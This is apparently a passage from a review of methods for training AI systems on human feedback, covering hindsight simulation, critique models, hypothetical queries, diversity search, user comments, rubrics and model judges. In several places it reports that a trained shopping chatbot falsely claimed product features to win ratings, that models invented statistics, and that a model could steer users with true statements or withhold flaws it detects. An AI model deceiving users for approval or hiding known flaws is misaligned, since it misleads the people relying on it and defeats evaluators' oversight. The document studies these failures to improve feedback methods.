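Liang and colleagues also prove that evaluators' choices approach the ideal ones as evaluators see more of the future. If they see N steps, the part they miss can distort the difference between two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of possible rewards at each step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the distortion can be as large as 9 when evaluators see none of the future, but at most 1.1 when they see 20 steps and 0.05 when they see 50. The proof does not cover cases where the world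 model predicts the future incorrectly.

In the training experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shopper, the world model and the evaluator. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the feature the shopper needed and up to 1 if it was suitable and cheap, and buying nothing scored 0. A smaller Llama chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' purchases averaged −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products did not have. With simulated hindsight, average satisfaction fell to 0.41, but the average purchase score rose to 0.18.

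Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two trained chatbots in ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and decided whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
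| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by satisfaction at the end of the conversation would have judged them equal. This is the clearest evidence so far that the timing of a rating can matter more than the number of people who give it. But each scenario depended on a plain fact, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. People judged only the finished chatbots, and a language model made the comparisons used in training, so the study does not show how well people's hindsight would work as a training signal.

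The method also depends on how accurately the world model simulates the future. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, the average value of a purchase fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They explain that the chatbot has no incentive to distort its claims, because the world model's errors do not depend on those claims. But the chatbot also influences which product people buy, and the errors can depend on that. If television A breaks down in 40 per cent of homes and B in 20 per cent, but the world model predicts 10 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, training would reward the chatbot for steering people to A, which it could do using only true statements. Those people would be twice as likely to end up with a broken television as if they had bought B.

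People are harder to simulate than products such as televisions. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) argues the point in its title but still recommends using language models to generate data on situations that are dangerous or unethical to record, such as certain therapeutic encounters. In those situations, developers have the least evidence for checking whether the simulation is right. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect would need a more adaptive simulation. The result of advice about a quarrel, for instance, depends on how the other person responds.

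Hindsight doesn't help good outputs that no one is shown. It also helps little when people's taste has yet to develop. A simulation could predict that a listener will love a tune by the tenth hearing, but the listener would have to trust the prediction and vote for a tune that still sounds unpleasant.

### Showing the flaws

Evaluators can find some flaws in an output without waiting to see its consequences, if they have enough time and know where to look. The people misled by RLHF-trained models' invented statistics might have done better if someone had pointed these out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. Hired labellers wrote critiques of summaries, and the model learned to write similar ones and to predict which critiques were valid and helpful.

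Labellers read a summary of one aspect of a long passage and wrote every criticism they could think of. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, starting with those it rated most helpful. Those who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws and took only slightly longer. For summaries written by the model, labellers working alone found fault with 54 per cent and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those who saw critiques found fault with 78 per cent and gave an average of 4.9.

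Labellers could have found more fault because they believed bad suggestions. To check, the researchers asked other labellers to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. People found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time with help. The writers of these summaries considered 73 per cent of the unaided criticisms valid, and 71 per cent of the aided ones. But people wrote more criticisms with help, so invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

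These results support the idea that a program can direct people's attention to real mistakes, although even with help people missed more than half of the planted ones. They do not show that the help leads to a better generator, because Saunders and colleagues did not train one on the assisted judgments. They had first tried a task in which people compared answers, as evaluators do in RLHF, but found it harder to work with. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them, so a model may not mention flaws it can detect.

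In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel checked the problems that nine AI reviewers reported in clean copies of scientific papers. On machine-learning papers, six of the nine had a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent. But among the most advanced systems, 67 per cent of the mathematical errors reported in machine-learning papers and 30 per cent of those reported in astrophysics papers were clearly false, compared with 3 per cent of reports about general issues. An evaluator who cannot follow the mathematics will find reports of mathematical errors the hardest to check, and may reject a sound paper because of them.

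The false-alarm rate can also be a poor guide to how much time a critic wastes. With more structured instructions, GPT-5.5 made 9 false reports about the machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9 to 13 per cent because it made fewer reports overall (69 instead of 131).

Evaluators who read only the most serious warnings may still see many false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one language model reviewed another's work and labelled 70 per cent of its correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 55 per cent of its false alarms. If half of all its findings were correct, only 56 per cent of those with the two serious labels would be correct. By a rough keyword count, 136 of the 1,995 false alarms were claims that a feature or tool did not exist, probably because the two models' training data differed. A critic could likewise fault an unusual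 output just because it is unfamiliar.

Some apparent false alarms point to real errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers tried to induce particular false claims in a system's answers, then looked at answers that an AI judge had flagged even though they avoided the false claim. People reviewed 25 of these and found no clear false alarm. The judge had found a different error in 22 of them, two came from labelling mistakes and one was unclear. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 12 per cent. The false alarms counted in *When Does a Second Model Help?* also include real defects that were already in the material.

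A critic that raises false alarms can still save people work. In *ACT as Human* (2025), language models acted as critics, picking out suspicious labels in image collections for people to recheck. With the same budget for human work on a collection of about 50,000 images, people rechecked 2,692 correct labels when the best critic picked them, compared with 4,866 when labels were picked at random.

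Critics cannot supply facts they do not have. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared people and chatbots at finding usability problems in screenshots. The human inspectors' false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 14 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Gemini and 18 per cent for ChatGPT. Many of the chatbots' false alarms were guesses about things a screenshot does not show, such as whether the program confirms an action. Critiques therefore help most when the flaw is visible to the evaluator but easy to miss.

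A critic does not suggest outputs that the generator never made, and it may reinforce existing taste. Saunders and colleagues' model learned from criticisms that labellers wrote, so a similar critic for music would probably flag the same faults in a strange melody that today's listeners hear. It could also help listeners notice something new, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

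A robot that learns only from reactions to what it does has to do something harmful, such as driving off a cliff, before people can tell it not to. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues showed evaluators hypothetical behaviour instead, using an algorithm called ReQueST. Like the exploration bonuses that theorists have proposed, it lets people judge cases they would otherwise never see.

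1. The system explores its surroundings, and a program learns from the record to predict what each action leads to.
2. Using these predictions, the algorithm invents short sequences of behaviour to ask about.
3. An evaluator labels each step in a sequence "good", "neutral" or "unsafe".
4. The developers train several copies of a reward model on all the labels so far. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the evaluator is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
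5. Only then does the system act, planning ahead with the learned predictions and rewards.

In step 2, the algorithm looks for the sequence that maximises J + λ log p, where J measures how useful the sequence would be as a question and p is its probability according to the learned predictions. A large λ keeps the questions realistic, while a small one allows more extreme cases that may make no sense to the evaluator. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, each of which produces a different kind of question.

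| The algorithm looks for behaviour with | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The most disagreement between copies of the reward model | Settle cases that the existing labels leave open |
| The highest predicted reward | Catch bad behaviour that the reward model mistakes for good |
| The lowest predicted reward | Collect more examples of danger |
| The greatest difference from earlier questions | Cover behaviour that no one has judged yet |

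In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. From a few demonstrations, the reward model wrongly inferred that continuing up and to the right, past the goal, was good. The questions about high predicted reward therefore clustered in the upper right corner. The evaluator labelled that area neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent had acted on it. Reddy and colleagues then started the agent near the trap, in a part of the map it had rarely visited in training. The agent never fell in, whereas agents trained only on reactions to real behaviour had not learned about the trap and fell in 75 per cent of the time.

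These evaluators were programs that always gave the right label, and the researchers had chosen the new starting point to expose the weakness of learning from real behaviour. When the agent started in the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. The same was true of a test with handwritten digits. ReQueST did beat the simpler methods in a car-racing game even without a new starting point, mainly because its questions covered more varied situations. Questions about situations with low predicted reward helped most there, because the car seldom left the road in ordinary driving.

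ReQueST also began with knowledge that the other methods lacked. In the map test, the researchers supplied the rules of movement and let the algorithm query any position. In the digit test, they withheld the digits 0 to 4 from the ordinary training environment but included them in the data for the image generator. The experiments show that generated examples can transfer such knowledge to a reward model, but not how a system could generate a good melody unlike anything in its data.

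Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with real people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and a program learned from this to generate video of what would happen next. Evaluators then spent ten hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each that showed how well the agent was doing at every moment.

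The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard agent that learned from the true score collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the remaining falls were mistakes by the contractors. The agent's safety barely changed when Rahtz and colleagues removed those falls from the data, so it could learn to avoid the edge without a record of anyone falling.

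Coverage was still a problem with imagined cases. When evaluators used only the three labels, the agent barely collected one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed it eating an apple, so there was almost nothing to label "good". The curves worked better because people could also reward the agent for getting closer to an apple. But the curves alone would have taught it to stand beside an apple without eating it, so the researchers added a programmed bonus for eating.

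The method still relies on people to recognise danger, or at least its approach. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup would go from safe to broken with no warning stage. They also expect that future systems may find harmful actions that people cannot recognise as harmful. Learning the predictions takes the most work, but researchers can skip this when they already have an accurate simulator. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) adapted ReQueST in this way to compare it with a new method.

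A program that writes music can produce a bad tune without hurting anyone, so simulating its output first is less valuable. Choosing which outputs to ask people about would still be useful. Before training a generator on a reward model, developers could search for the outputs the reward model scores highest and ask people about those. Any that people dislike would reveal errors in the reward model that training would otherwise exploit.

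### Showing more variety

Choosing the better output at every step can prevent a search from finding the best one. Suppose a generator changes one feature of a melody at a time and keeps the change if listeners prefer the result. It starts with a fast melody in an ordinary scale, worth 2 points to them. Switching to an unusual scale or a slow tempo alone lowers the value to 1, but making both changes raises it to 5. Listeners will reject either change on its own, so the search will stop at 2 even though their votes are accurate.

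A search could avoid this trap by keeping the best melody of each kind. It would keep the fast melody in the unusual scale, which scores lower than the original but is the best of its kind so far. Slowing it down would then produce the melody worth 5. Researchers call this approach quality diversity. Novelty search goes further and rewards an output only for differing from earlier ones.

Both approaches need a definition of "different". Twenty features, each present or absent, give more than a million kinds of melody, and most of the distinctions would mean nothing to a listener. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore use people's feedback to learn which differences matter. Their method found more variety than methods that derived the differences from data alone, and did about as well as definitions written by hand. It also made the pictures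 from a text-to-image generator considerably more diverse. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a similar advantage over definitions derived from data alone on a standard set of test problems.

This changes the question that evaluators answer. People may be able to tell that a melody is different long before they like it, and a search that keeps the melody gives them time to come to like it. But a difference that no one can hear yet would not count, and the search still needs a measure of quality to choose the best melody of each kind.

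Developers can also replace people's feedback with AI feedback. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) does this for opinion pieces and short stories. Its human evaluators, who were co-authors and selected colleagues, judged the texts in a blind test. Blinding reduces the risk of favouritism, but these evaluators are a poor guide to what ordinary readers would value.

Variety can help users as well as search algorithms. A chatbot usually answers a request for a picture with a finished picture, and users tend to keep adjusting it instead of considering other ideas. HAICo, a system introduced in *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025), shows a grid of ideas before it makes any picture. It prompts a language model to find connections in distant fields, such as mythology, history and internet culture. For a poster to discourage students from using their phones, one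 suggestion was the "Interrupting Cow", based on a meme. Users can choose an idea, edit it or add their own. They then refine the picture with menus that offer several interpretations of their request.

In the study, 24 people made posters with both HAICo and ChatGPT, which used the same underlying models. Five raters scored the posters without knowing which system had produced them. HAICo's posters averaged 3.22 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.41 for ChatGPT's. Each person's set of posters was also more varied with HAICo, scoring 0.48 against 0.36 on a measure of how far apart the images were. People pursued an average of 2.9 separate ideas with HAICo and 2.0 with ChatGPT. The raters found no significant difference in how useful the posters would be for promoting the intended behaviour.

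The study compared two whole systems, so it does not show which part of HAICo made the difference. In a separate test on the participants' opening requests, the instruction to look for distant connections produced more varied ideas than a plain request to be creative and diverse, but the test did not measure whether the posters improved. The study's sample was small and came mostly from computing, and four of the five raters had also been participants. Two participants felt less like authors with HAICo because they were guiding and selecting the system's ideas instead of developing their own.

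Wen, Phung and colleagues did not train the generator on people's choices, but a grid like theirs could supply more informative data than a thumbs up. Choosing one idea out of nine gives eight comparisons, if the user considered them all, and the nine include ideas the user would never have requested. The grid would still contain only ideas that the language model can already produce when asked. It may also change what people ask for. Eight participants said they planned to start future tasks by asking for ideas, and a few who had used HAICo first then asked ChatGPT for ideas.

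## Trials of richer signals than a rating

A user who picks one poster idea from a grid of nine shows which idea they like best, but not why they like it or what a tenth idea should look like. They could explain their choice in words or edit the poster. Researchers have tried several ways of learning from such responses. Some let people ask for things they have never seen, while others only let them explain a reaction more fully.

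### One disliked ending

Suppose a generator writes a story about a girl who keeps a lighthouse lit through a storm. The last line reveals that she dreamed it all, and a reader who had enjoyed the story feels cheated. The reader could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the system learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | The reader disliked the story | Which part they disliked, and why |
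| Comment: "The dream made the storm pointless" | The fault lies in the ending | Which ending would work |
| Edit: a ship now signals its thanks at dawn | One ending the reader prefers | Why they prefer it, and whether other stories need the same change |
| Principle: "Never undo a story's events in its last line" | What to avoid in every story | What to write instead, and any exceptions |

Suppose a story gets a thumbs-down and eight of its features are equally likely to be the reason. Each further vote can at best halve the list, so the system would need at least three more votes on carefully varied stories to find the cause, whereas a comment naming it would identify it immediately.

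The edited story differs from the original only in its last line, so a comparison of the two can only be about the ending. The edit also supplies an ending that the generator might have written once in a million attempts, so readers would almost never have had the chance to vote for it. But the reader has to be able to write a good ending.

The principle applies to stories that nobody has written yet, but it may be too broad. The same reader might love another story whose last line reveals that everything was a dream, and a system that followed the principle would never write it.

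### What comments add

Researchers disagree about how much chatbot users' follow-up comments help. Liu and colleagues had limited success training a model on real complaints. They also had a large model rewrite answers with and without the user's feedback, and a reward model gave higher scores to the answers written without it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was at fault. They first separated useful corrections from personal requests, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model decided whether each comment in a collection of real conversations should apply to every future user who asked the same question. The model kept 47.9 per cent of the comments. A human annotator checked 165 of its decisions and considered 86.1 per cent correct.

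This filter suits factual corrections, but it removes many of the comments that reveal the most about taste, perhaps including the reader's complaint about the dream.

To find out what user comments add to a model's own criticism, the researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. For example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so it would delete all users. Two language models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's comment.

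| What the model knew about the error | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by the smaller Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The middle rows come from a smaller sample. Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for Qwen's first and last rows (42.7 and 77.9 per cent), but the gain is similar. Being told only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down conveys, gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction.

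With 1,000 comments from real users, Gemini's success rate rose from 70 to 89 per cent and Qwen's from 26 to 53 per cent. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors. A program counted a revision as successful if it dealt with the user's comment, and only one of the two versions had access to that comment. A model that followed a mistaken comment would therefore still have been counted as successful. People's verdicts also matched the program's only weakly on the real comments (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

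Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases in which only the revision made with a comment had fixed the problem. When Gemini had made the revisions, a stronger model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6 per cent of the cases with planted errors and 34 per cent of those with real comments. The same judge preferred an intact answer to its faulty copy at least 96 per cent of the time when the two differed in little but the planted error. The revisions made without comments contained more changes of style, which seem to have skewed its choices. A developer who relied on this judge could wrongly conclude that users' comments did not help.

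The study tested revision rather than training, although its authors expect the findings to carry over. It also provides little evidence about creative writing, which the main results exclude because a manual check found that the planted errors had spoiled only 59 per cent of the creative answers, compared with 92 per cent of the technical ones. An error such as swapping cause and effect ruins an explanation of inflation but may not ruin a story.

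A comment can ask for something new, as the request for a vegan recipe does, but that user already knew that vegan pasta existed. A comment also responds to the answer the chatbot gave, which may keep the user from thinking of a very different one.

### Turning complaints into revisions

In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a program edit websites, because most people who find a website confusing could not rewrite it themselves.

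1. Two language models, Qwen 27B and Inkling, each built 100 websites that imitated real ones.
2. Twenty-four people each tried to complete a task on 15 of the websites while a browser extension recorded their screens. They then watched the recordings and wrote comments.
3. A coding agent, a program that writes and changes software, revised the websites to fix the problems.
4. The researchers worked these changes into the record of how each website had been built, as if the model had written the better version from the start, and trained the model on the new record.

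The researchers compared four sources of criticism. The participants wrote 341 comments. Another language model watched the recordings for signs of confusion or faults and listed 585 problems. A program that used the websites itself reported 544, and one that only read their code reported 2,979. The researchers trained a separate version of each model on the revisions from each source and had every version build 14 new websites.

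| Source of criticism | Tasks completed, Inkling | Tasks completed, Qwen | Arena score, Inkling | Arena score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.8% | 83.7% | 997 | 1007 |
| Participants' comments | 75.5% | 86.4% | intermediate | intermediate |
| Recordings of participants | 84.8% | 90.8% | 1023 | 1014 |
| A program using the websites | 82.6% | 89.7% | 1003 | 997 |
| A program reading the code | 71.7% | 83.2% | 974 | 982 |

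A program attempted the tasks, but the arena scores come from six human annotators, who made 400 comparisons and chose the website that better supported a given task. Every version started at 1000 points and gained or lost at most four points per comparison. The versions trained on recordings scored highest for both models, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The 7-point lead over the original Qwen corresponds to only two or three extra wins in the 80 comparisons each version took part in. Li, Ge and colleagues therefore do not claim to have established a ranking.

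If recordings do work better than comments, people may be revealing problems that they do not notice or cannot describe. But the recordings yielded more criticisms per website than the participants wrote, so the amount of feedback could explain the difference. The amount cannot be the only factor, because reading the code produced by far the most criticisms and the lowest arena scores. Reading the code had also led to the best or joint best immediate repairs, so feedback that helps repair one website does not necessarily teach a system to build the next one well.

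The participants did not request the revised websites or see them before the models trained on them. One program inferred from people's behaviour what had troubled them, and a coding agent chose how to fix it. The agent had instructions to keep each website's intended functions, so someone who wanted a quite different kind of website would probably not have got one. This method can produce something its users have never seen, but the coding agent chooses what to produce.

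### Combining kinds of feedback

Each kind of response leaves out some information, so collecting several kinds might fill the gaps. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions. A description scores a whole group of similar situations, so it is the closest of the six to a stated principle. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind, then used each model to train programs in ten simulated environments, with tasks such as making a body walk and merging a car into traffic.

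Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Descriptions also withstood random errors better than ratings and comparisons did. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback in one environment, but in another it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that using a few well-chosen models would work better than using all six.

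Programs with access to the true score, or expert programs trained on it, generated all the feedback, so the six kinds could disagree only because of random noise or the experts' imperfections. Real people can contradict themselves more systematically. A reader might condemn dream endings in principle and then edit a story to include one. Averaging the two responses would produce a compromise without showing which to trust. The experiment also supplied 10,000 items of each kind, and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

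A demonstration can introduce behaviour the system has never tried, and in principle a description can too. However, the descriptions in this experiment came from grouping situations in recordings of earlier programs, so they covered only what those programs had encountered.

### Asking before anything exists

A demonstration requires someone who can do the task. People may find it easier to answer questions about what they want, and a system can ask these before it has produced anything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4 conduct such interviews, a method they call generative active task elicitation. It used one of three kinds of question:

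- Invented examples, such as an article about yoga and mental health that the person might or might not want to read
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health
- Open questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why

The study's 388 participants each spent up to five minutes using one method on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants instead wrote a short description of their preferences or labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, yes or no.

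Interviews gave better results than having no information in all three subjects, though for email addresses the improvement was significant only with invented examples. Interviews also did better than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and people generally found them no more demanding. In the test with articles, open questions worked significantly better than asking people to label existing articles. Li, Tamkin and colleagues report that interviews raised considerations people had not anticipated, and they found no sign that the interviews changed people's preferences.

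A stated principle can leave out exceptions. In the email task, one participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". An interview that happened to include such an address could have revealed the exception. On average, the written descriptions for this task led to slightly worse predictions than no information, although that could be due to chance.

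Of the methods tested here, interviews give people the most freedom to ask for something that does not exist yet. But the study measured only how well GPT-4 predicted people's judgments, not whether a generator could make what they described. People also have to know what they want. A listener who has never heard a gamelan, an Indonesian percussion orchestra, could answer fifty questions about music without asking for one. The interviewer could play a recording, but the listener would then be reacting to an existing output.

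Later work has trained or designed better interviewers, but often with less of this freedom. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to ask up to ten questions and tests it on a simulated user whose preferences are written down in advance. The simulated user replies "No Preference" if its profile does not contain an answer, so the test leaves out preferences that a person might discover only by thinking about the question. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had found that language models could imitate people well about articles or email addresses, but not about the ethics of stealing bread.

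*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a baseline interviewer that asks only how people want information presented. It might ask them to rate from 1 to 5 how much detail they want. Such questions are quick to answer, but they mostly cover differences the designers already had in mind.

### Written criteria

A stated principle can become a training signal if a program checks outputs against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, a language model wrote criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model graded answers against these criteria, and the grades served as rewards.

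One version adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets the essential and optional criteria scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In a second version, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The second version worked better overall, perhaps because fixed weights don't suit some questions well.

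In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 new requests from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The grader's general impression | 23.9% |
| The grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
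| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written criteria did about as well as human ones, but only when the model was given a good answer. Experts still contributed by supplying or approving that answer instead of grading many. Criteria written without it were barely better than having the grader compare outputs with a reference. Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric method a significant improvement on that comparison, but a gap of 0.3 points does not support this.

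HealthBench also favours a method that trains on rubrics, because the benchmark uses them too, and the same language model graded answers in training and in testing. Rubrics brought a smaller relative improvement, up to 7 per cent, on multiple-choice science questions. Since these questions have correct answers, this is better evidence that the model had learned something more general than how to satisfy a grader.

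The rubrics existed before the trained model had written anything, so they could include only the faults their writer expected, whereas people who grade outputs often revise their criteria as they go. For example, removing the criteria for pitfalls made no difference to the score, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to anticipate the most common or serious failures.

A rubric derived from one answer can also penalise a better answer. For a question about severe acidosis, the reference answer recommends about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. A doctor with good reasons for a different dose would lose points. Requiring the reference dose may be a sensible safeguard in medicine, but a rubric taken from an admired story would make every new story resemble it.

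Experiments from 2026 use rubrics alongside rewards for correct answers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one team used answer checks for problems with definite solutions and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. Another team used criteria that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. Rubrics can thus cover some qualities that a reward for the final answer would miss, provided someone can describe those qualities.

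Criteria can also come from people's choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a language model look at two options and list general reasons why different people might prefer each, such as a taste for satirical humour. The aim is to put what a preference model has inferred into words that people can edit. A reader could then find "dislikes sad endings" in their profile and replace it with "dislikes endings that undo the story". But the reasons all come from comparing existing options, so a person who wants something that neither option suggests has to add it themselves.

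### Models as judges

A grader using a rubric still has to judge whether an answer is clear or well argued. If a language model could make such judgments as well as experts do, developers could get expert-level feedback on every output. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic, tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the "correct" answer is the proposal that one researcher scored at least two points higher, and that researcher had to be strongly confident in both scores after the discussion.

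The filtering was necessary because researchers' first opinions agreed only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. After researchers discussed in pairs, their strongly confident opinions agreed with those of researchers from the other pair 68 per cent of the time. Averaging two partners' original scores did not produce a similar improvement, so the discussions themselves seem to have helped.

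On the final benchmark, the other researchers' scores favoured the "correct" proposal 77 per cent of the time, which is the estimate of expert accuracy. The 19 models tested scored between 41 and 60 per cent, and Anthropic's Fable 5 came first. This is weak evidence of skill, because with only 92 pairs, the best of 19 judges guessing independently would be expected to score about 60 per cent. But Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, and from 46 to 58 per cent when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes pure luck less likely.

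The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often did not follow them. When Baig and colleagues hid the question from five leading models, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A generator trained on such a judge would learn to do exactly what the request says, even when a better idea would depart from it.

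The models also gave novelty too little weight. When the five models were asked separately which proposal was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (between 0.36 and 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. Apparently the models could identify a quality that went with the researchers' choices but did not use it when making their own. Better instructions or training might correct this, and the benchmark could be used to check.

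A perfect score would show only that a model could predict the opinion of one confident researcher. If that opinion were right on 80 per cent of the pairs, a judge that was always right would score only 80 per cent. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores disagreed with that researcher's choice, so a judge that sided with the majority on those pairs would lose points.

Discussion can correct some of the experts' errors. A language model classified 129 of their disagreements and attributed 17 per cent to misreading and 9 per cent to ignorance of earlier work. But it attributed 23 per cent to different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent to different views of what matters in a proposal. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about expectations, but nobody carried out the proposals.

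A model judge could still be useful even if it judged no better than the experts it learned from. If it learned to predict what experts think after an hour of discussion, it could judge thousands of outputs that no expert has time to read, including unusual ones. It would be extrapolating to the unusual ones, though, and the benchmark offers little evidence about them because a single model wrote all the proposals. Such a judge also doesn't give people a new way to ask for what they want. To learn more than the panel knows, it would need outside evidence, such as the results of the proposed research.
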